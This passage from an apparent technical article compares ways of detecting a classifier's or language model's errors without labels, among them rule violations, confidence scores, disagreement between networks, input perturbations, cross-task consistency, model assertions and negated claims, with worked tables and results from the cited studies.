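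Grading the rules allows for exceptions, but it doesn't help with borderline cases, because pHEX still treats every label as either true or false of an object. For example, Uijlings and colleagues mention that it is unclear whether a stool meets one dataset's definition of "chair". Clearer annotation instructions can settle that question where no value of *q* can.

### Finding out what went wrong

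Suppose a network answers "yes" to both "child" and "male", which a rule list declares exclusive. As with any prediction that breaks a rule, the fault may lie in the network, the rule or the way the dataset assigns labels. Often the only way to find out is to look at the input.

| What the photograph shows | Where the fault lies |
|---|---|
| One boy | The rule, because both labels are true |
| One man | The network, because "child" is wrong |
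| A girl beside a man | The unit of labelling, because each label is true of a different person |
| A person of about 18 | The dataset's definition of "child", which has to say where childhood ends |

Exclusion rules concern one object, but many datasets attach labels to whole images, so a rule that holds for one person can fail when an image shows two people. Xiong and colleagues allow their networks to break some rules partly because an image can, in rare cases, carry both "dog" and "cat".

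An investigator can find many bad rules in advance by checking them against labels that people have supplied, after adding every superclass those labels imply. In Deng and colleagues' training data, each image has a single label, so a photograph labelled "husky" has no "dog" label. Without the added labels, every husky photograph would appear to break the inclusion rule that huskies are dogs.

If human labels still break a rule, hundreds of violations from different annotators suggest that the rule is false, while two or three could be labelling mistakes. Uijlings and colleagues faced this problem when they compared the original labels of several datasets with a later relabelling. A few objects labelled "tent" had become "kite", although the two classes are unrelated. Low counts helped the researchers spot such errors, but they looked at every pair of labels before deciding. A rare but valid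 combination also has a low count, so automatically deleting every rare pair would bring back the false rules of the co-occurrence method.

For unlabelled inputs, the investigator can draw a random sample of each rule's violations and judge only the labels that the rule mentions. If "child" and "male" are both correct in most of the sample, the investigator should drop the rule. If 20 sampled violations are all network errors, the investigator can be 95 per cent confident that false alarms make up less than 14 per cent of that rule's violations. The sample must come from the new inputs, because a rule derived from co-occurrence never raises a false alarm on the data that produced it.

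## How the check compares with other label-free checks

A developer with few reliable rules can look for errors in other ways that need no labels. The simplest is to flag low-confidence predictions. Other checks compare the network's predictions with those of a second network, its own predictions on an altered input, or its outputs for a related task. These checks can catch errors that break no exclusion or inclusion rule, but most give weaker evidence of an error than a rule violation does.

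### Three checks on eight predictions

Suppose two networks, A and B, each answer yes or no for the labels dog, husky and cat. Both learned from the same photographs but started from different random values. The developer uses A and checks its predictions in three ways:

- The rule check flags answers that break "every husky is a dog" or "no dog is a cat".
- The confidence check flags a prediction if A gives any of its three answers a probability below 0.8.
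- The comparison flags a prediction if B's answers differ from A's.

The table shows eight invented predictions. The number in brackets is A's confidence in its least certain answer.

| Photograph | A says yes to | B says yes to | A is | Rules | Confidence | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: husky | dog, husky (0.97) | dog, husky | right | – | – | – |
| 2: cat | cat (0.70) | cat | right | – | flag | – |
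| 3: beagle | dog (0.92) | dog, husky | right | – | – | flag |
| 4: husky | husky (0.90) | husky | wrong | flag | – | – |
| 5: beagle | cat (0.62) | cat | wrong | – | flag | – |
| 6: cat | dog (0.93) | cat | wrong | – | – | flag |
| 7: husky | dog, cat (0.60) | dog, husky | wrong | flag | flag | flag |
| 8: husky | cat (0.98) | cat | wrong | – | – | – |

A makes five errors. Each of the three checks catches two of these errors, and together the checks catch four but also flag two correct predictions. On photograph 4, A is confident and B makes the same mistake, so only the rule check catches the error. On photograph 8, A is again confident and B again makes the same mistake, but A's prediction breaks no rule, so all three checks miss the error.

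### What a warning proves

The rule check raises no false alarms in this example because a violation of a true rule always means that one of A's answers is wrong. Most other checks do not prove that the network in use made a mistake. On photograph 3, for instance, the networks disagree because B is wrong.

| Check | What it needs besides the network | What a warning proves |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusion and inclusion rules | true rules, and several answers about each object | at least one of the network's answers is wrong |
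| A claim and its negation | a correctly formed negation | at least one of the model's two answers is wrong |
| Comparison of two networks | a second network that predicts the same labels | at least one of the two networks is wrong |
| Changed input | changes that leave the right answer the same | the answer to the original or to the changed input is wrong |
| Related tasks | outputs for several tasks, and a way to convert one into another | an output or the conversion is wrong |
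| Hand-written assertion | someone who knows what should normally hold | an error, but only if the assertion has no exceptions |
| Low confidence | nothing | nothing |

A network can pass these checks and still be inaccurate. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) describes this limit for two experts who take the same test. Any disagreement means that at least one of them made a mistake, but if they agree on every question, they could have any score from zero to 100 per cent.

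Corrada-Emmanuel uses disagreement to build an alarm. The user sets a minimum accuracy for every label, and the alarm goes off if no possible answer key would let all the experts reach it. In the paper's example, the creators of the test set and GPT-4 each compare 25 pairs of chatbot answers and decide whether the first is better, the second is better or they tie. The creators chose "first" 5 times, "second" 10 times and "tie" 10 times. GPT-4 chose "first" 4 times, "second" 18 times and "tie" 3 times.

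Even without knowing the right answers, we can show that at least one grader was right on no more than two thirds of the pairs for at least one label. If both graders had done better than that on every label, "first" could be the right answer for at most 5 pairs, because GPT-4 chose it only 4 times. "Second" could be right for at most 14, because the creators chose it 10 times, and a tie for at most 4, because GPT-4 chose it 3 times. These limits add up to 23 pairs, but there were 25.

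Corrada-Emmanuel reports that the alarm goes off for any required accuracy above 46 per cent, but the counts do not support a threshold that low. If the right answers were 6 "first", 15 "second" and 4 ties, both graders could have given the totals above while being right on at least two thirds of each kind.

The alarm does not identify which grader is at fault. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) points out that two graders can have identical totals without agreeing on any item. Comparing their answers item by item would reveal the disagreement.

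### Low confidence

Unlike the rule check, the confidence check can flag errors by softmax classifiers.

In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, Kalita and Singh (2026) measured how well confidence separates right predictions from wrong ones. They tested four standard image networks on three sets of everyday images and one set of retinal scans. The average AUROC was 87.6, compared with 50 for guessing.

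The check misses errors that the network makes confidently. In each test of 1,000 images, about 600 predictions had a confidence of at least 90 per cent, and about 15 of those were wrong. A developer who accepted only these predictions would let those errors through and still have to review the other 400 or so images.

Confidence is also a poor guide to the error rate if taken at face value. In *ShiftGuard* (2026), a ten-class classifier averaged 98.1 per cent confidence but was right on only 92.4 per cent of the same images. Its confidence still ranked errors well, with an AUROC of 92.3, because a ranking depends only on the order of the confidence scores.

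In *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, Shin and Kim (2026) attribute some confident errors to how confidence is computed. It is a single number calculated at the end of the network, so it barely responds to some changes in the network's internal features. Their detector, CANARY, matched or improved on confidence in 382 of 385 tests on shifted images, with the largest gains where confidence performed worst.

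A developer can also use confidence to estimate accuracy on a batch of new images. One common method uses labelled images to set a confidence threshold. If the network is right on 90 per cent of these images, the method sets the threshold so that 90 per cent of the network's predictions on them are above it. The estimated accuracy on the new images is the share of predictions above the same threshold.

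*Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (Deng, Tu and colleagues, 2025) compares the threshold method with 11 others. One experiment tested how well each method ranks networks by accuracy on unlabelled images. For ImageNet networks, the threshold method's rankings had an average correlation of 0.94 with the true rankings. On Camelyon17, a set of tissue images that may show tumours, the correlation was only 0.11.

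A measure that also accounts for how evenly the predictions are spread over the classes reached 0.77 on Camelyon17. Balcan and colleagues' theory also uses predicted frequencies, because a failing network may overuse a few labels. But an uneven spread can be correct. On wildlife photographs in which some species are much more common than others, a measure based only on spread tended to rank the better networks lower.

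### Disagreement between networks

Two networks that each have an error rate of 10 per cent can disagree on anywhere from none of the inputs, if they make identical errors, to 20 per cent of them, if they never err on the same input. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, found a much closer relationship between disagreement and error in practice. They trained the same kind of network twice on the same data, changing only the random starting values or the order of the examples. On three sets of small images, the error rate was typically between 1 and 1.3 times the disagreement rate.

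A model's error rate and the rate at which two training runs disagree are provably equal, on average over runs, if the runs are *calibrated* as a group, meaning roughly that the share of runs that predict a label matches how often that label is right. Suppose 90 per cent of runs predict "cat" and 10 per cent predict "dog" for each photograph in some group. If the runs are calibrated, 90 per cent of these photographs show cats and 10 per cent dogs. A randomly chosen run is then wrong 18 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9), and two randomly chosen runs also disagree 18 per cent of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1).

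If all the photographs show unusual dogs instead, the error rate is 90 per cent, but the disagreement rate is still 18 per cent. Confirming that the runs are calibrated on new data requires labels. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, also found that calibration can get worse as disagreement rises, which is when an estimate of the error rate matters most.

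Jiang and colleagues also trained networks on one style of picture and tested them on another, using photographs, art, cartoons and sketches. For networks pretrained on ImageNet, disagreement was close to the error rate in most cases, but not for three combinations of styles, including training on photographs and testing on sketches.

*Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) uses many networks to adjust for such shifts. On many datasets, if each network's accuracy on shifted data is plotted against its accuracy on familiar data, the points lie close to a straight line. When this holds, the rates at which pairs of networks agree tend to lie on nearly the same line. A developer can therefore find the line from unlabelled data and use it to estimate a network's accuracy on shifted data from its known accuracy on familiar data.

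The method fails where accuracies do not follow a line. According to *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024), the tissue images on which confidence did badly are one such case. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) warns that the method would systematically overestimate accuracy when networks rely on a *spurious correlation*, a pattern in the training data that does not hold elsewhere. For example, if most huskies in the training photographs stand on snow, many networks may use snow as evidence of a husky and give the same wrong answers.

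A more cautious method trains a second network, called a critic, to agree with the first on familiar data and disagree with it as much as possible on new data. Their disagreement gives an upper limit on how much the error rate has risen, provided the critic's answers differ from the first network's at least as much as the true labels do. *ODD* (Mishra and Liu, 2025) improved this method by no longer training the critic to disagree on new inputs that resemble the familiar data. The table compares estimates of accuracy under many kinds of shift.

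| Method | Average error of the estimate | Estimates that did not overstate accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 10.9 points | 10% |
| Confidence above a threshold | 6.6 points | 29% |
| Original critic | 15.3 points | 99% |
| Mishra and Liu's critic | 11.9 points | 93% |

Thresholded confidence gave the closest estimates on average, but it usually overestimated the network's performance. The critics' estimates were further off but rarely too high. Mishra and Liu's critic was less reliable for networks trained to treat familiar and new data alike, for which 27 per cent of its estimates were too high.

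*When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) uses forced disagreement to monitor networks that classify rows of a table. The monitor briefly retrains part of the network to contradict its own answers on a new batch while staying right on a small labelled set. On familiar data these goals conflict, so the network does worse on the labelled set. If the network can meet both goals easily, the monitor warns that the batch is unfamiliar. The developer can limit how often familiar batches cause false alarms, but the proof that the monitor detects unfamiliar ones covers only extreme shifts. The researchers tested the proof's condition on ten benchmarks, and none met it. A warning applies to the whole batch and does not identify which predictions are wrong.

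Comparing two networks input by input can identify likely errors, but it misses the ones they share. Gorbett and colleagues, who tested language models on true and false claims, give a formula for these. If two models wrongly accept shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of the false claims, and their errors have correlation ρ, the share that both accept is

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

Suppose one model wrongly accepts 10 per cent of the false claims and the other accepts 5 per cent. If their errors are independent, both models accept 0.5 per cent of the false claims, so disagreement exposes nine tenths of the better model's errors. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, both accept about 2.5 per cent, and disagreement exposes about half of the better model's errors.

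In Gorbett and colleagues' experiments with probes of models' internal activity, disagreement between two models' probes exposed about 40 per cent of the better probe's errors on average. Choosing the second model from a different family barely helped. It lowered the average rate of shared errors from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent with one type of probe but raised it from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent with another.

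### Changing the input

Rotating a photograph by two degrees does not change its correct label. If the network's label changes, either the original label or the new one is wrong. Kalita and Singh tested this idea with six slight changes to each image: rotation, blur, added noise, JPEG compression, higher brightness, and higher contrast. They scored each prediction by how often its label stayed the same and how little its confidence changed.

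This score was worse than confidence at finding errors, with an average AUROC of 81.9 against 87.6. Label changes alone reached 70.0. Among predictions with at least 90 per cent confidence, where a second check would be most useful, label changes did no better than chance (50.8).

Label changes mostly repeat what confidence already shows. A classifier computes a raw score for each class and picks the highest. If "cat" scores 5 and "dog" scores 2, a slight change to the image changes the label to "dog" only if "dog" gains at least 3 points on "cat". Confident predictions have wide gaps between their top scores, so their labels rarely change, whether they are right or wrong. When Kalita and Singh compared predictions with similar gaps, the scores of wrong predictions moved hardly more than those of right ones, giving an AUROC of 51.5.

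The check also raises many false alarms about the original answer. JPEG compression changed 21.7 per cent of the predictions on CIFAR-10, a set of small images with ten classes, but the networks were wrong on only about 14 per cent of the original images. More than a third of the changed predictions must therefore have been correct originally.

The opposite problem is that a network can keep a wrong label. On the retinal scans, one network was right only 63 per cent of the time but kept its label under about 90 per cent of the changes.

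The check was more useful when something had distorted the network's confidence. Kalita and Singh altered images slightly to fool the networks, then tried to distinguish them from unaltered ones. Checking the answers' stability gave an AUROC of 83, while confidence gave 37, which is worse than chance because the altered images tended to produce higher confidence. An attacker who knows about the check can evade it, but far fewer of the attacks then succeed. Stability also helped to find errors on noisy images, but not under other kinds of shift. With six changes per image, the network runs seven times, and the process took 8 to 15 times as long.

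### Related tasks and hand-written assertions

Some networks estimate several properties of the same scene, such as the distance to each point and the direction each surface faces. These outputs constrain each other, since the distances determine the surface directions. In *Robust Learning Through Cross-Task Consistency*, Zamir, Sax and colleagues (2020) trained networks to convert one kind of output into another. Their system can then produce the same output in different ways, for example by predicting surface directions directly from the image or by predicting distances first and converting them.

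The amount of disagreement between the routes is called "consistency energy". It had a correlation of 0.67 with the actual error and detected out-of-distribution inputs with an AUROC of 95. Unlike a rule violation, a high value does not prove that a prediction is wrong, because the conversion networks also make mistakes. The check also misses errors that are consistent with each other. For example, if a system mistakes a realistic mural of a corridor for a real corridor, its distances and surface directions may both be wrong but still match.

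Kirchheim and colleagues' traffic-sign system is a simple relative of this method, with a fixed list of rules in place of the learned conversions.

A *model assertion* is a more general tool. Kang, Raghavan and colleagues (2020), in *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models*, define it as a function that examines a model's inputs and outputs and indicates when an error may have occurred. One of their assertions flags an object that disappears from a video and reappears moments later. For each assertion, at least 88 per cent of the flagged outputs they sampled contained real errors. The model had made some of these errors with high confidence, so a confidence check would miss them.

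An exclusion rule is also an assertion, but it can hold without exception. The video assertion has exceptions because a car can briefly disappear behind a lorry. It also misses errors that don't change between frames, such as when a detector calls a lorry a car in every frame or never detects a pedestrian. An exclusion or inclusion rule might catch the mislabelled lorry if the detector also gives it a label that conflicts with "car".

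### A claim and its negation

A language model often answers questions that no taxonomy covers, but a developer can still check it with pairs of opposite claims, as Gorbett and colleagues did. If exactly one claim in a pair is true, a model that accepts both has made an error, just as a classifier has when its predictions violate a rule between labels.

Writing such pairs takes care, because two statements that look like opposites can both be true, as with "some of these birds are crows" and "some of these birds are not crows". A model that accepts both may be right, and the check would then raise a false alarm.

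The check misses flips, in which the model accepts only the false claim. Gorbett and colleagues measured the effect of this when two models check each other. On three datasets, 8 to 37 per cent of the claims that both models accepted in their text answers were false. From contradictions alone, one could prove only that at least 2 to 11 per cent were false. These figures are medians over pairs of models, adjusted for the models' tendency to answer "yes".

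### Combining the checks

Using two checks together helps only if the second adds information. *ShiftGuard* measures how far an image's internal features are from the typical features of its predicted class. This distance was larger on average for wrong predictions, but adding it to the confidence score lowered AUROC from 92.3 to 88.1. In Kalita and Singh's tests, adding label stability to a model that already used confidence changed its AUROC by only 0.1 points.

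Averaging the network's confidence over altered copies of an image worked better than checking whether the predicted label changed. On 14 networks trained on CIFAR-10, averaging raised the AUROC from 92.0 to 93.9. The copies improve the estimate of confidence, and counting label changes is a noisier way to get the same information.

Rule violations can add information that confidence lacks, because a network can assign high confidence to two contradictory predictions. In Kirchheim and colleagues' experiments, combining the two checks outperformed confidence alone on traffic signs but not on primates.

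Confidence can also help find errors that remain after two models agree. Gorbett and colleagues took the claims that two probes both accepted and ranked them by the confidence of the less certain probe. This ranking separated false claims from true ones with an AUROC of 77 and needed no labels beyond those used to train the probes. On datasets that the probes had not been trained on, the detection methods reached only 64 to 66.
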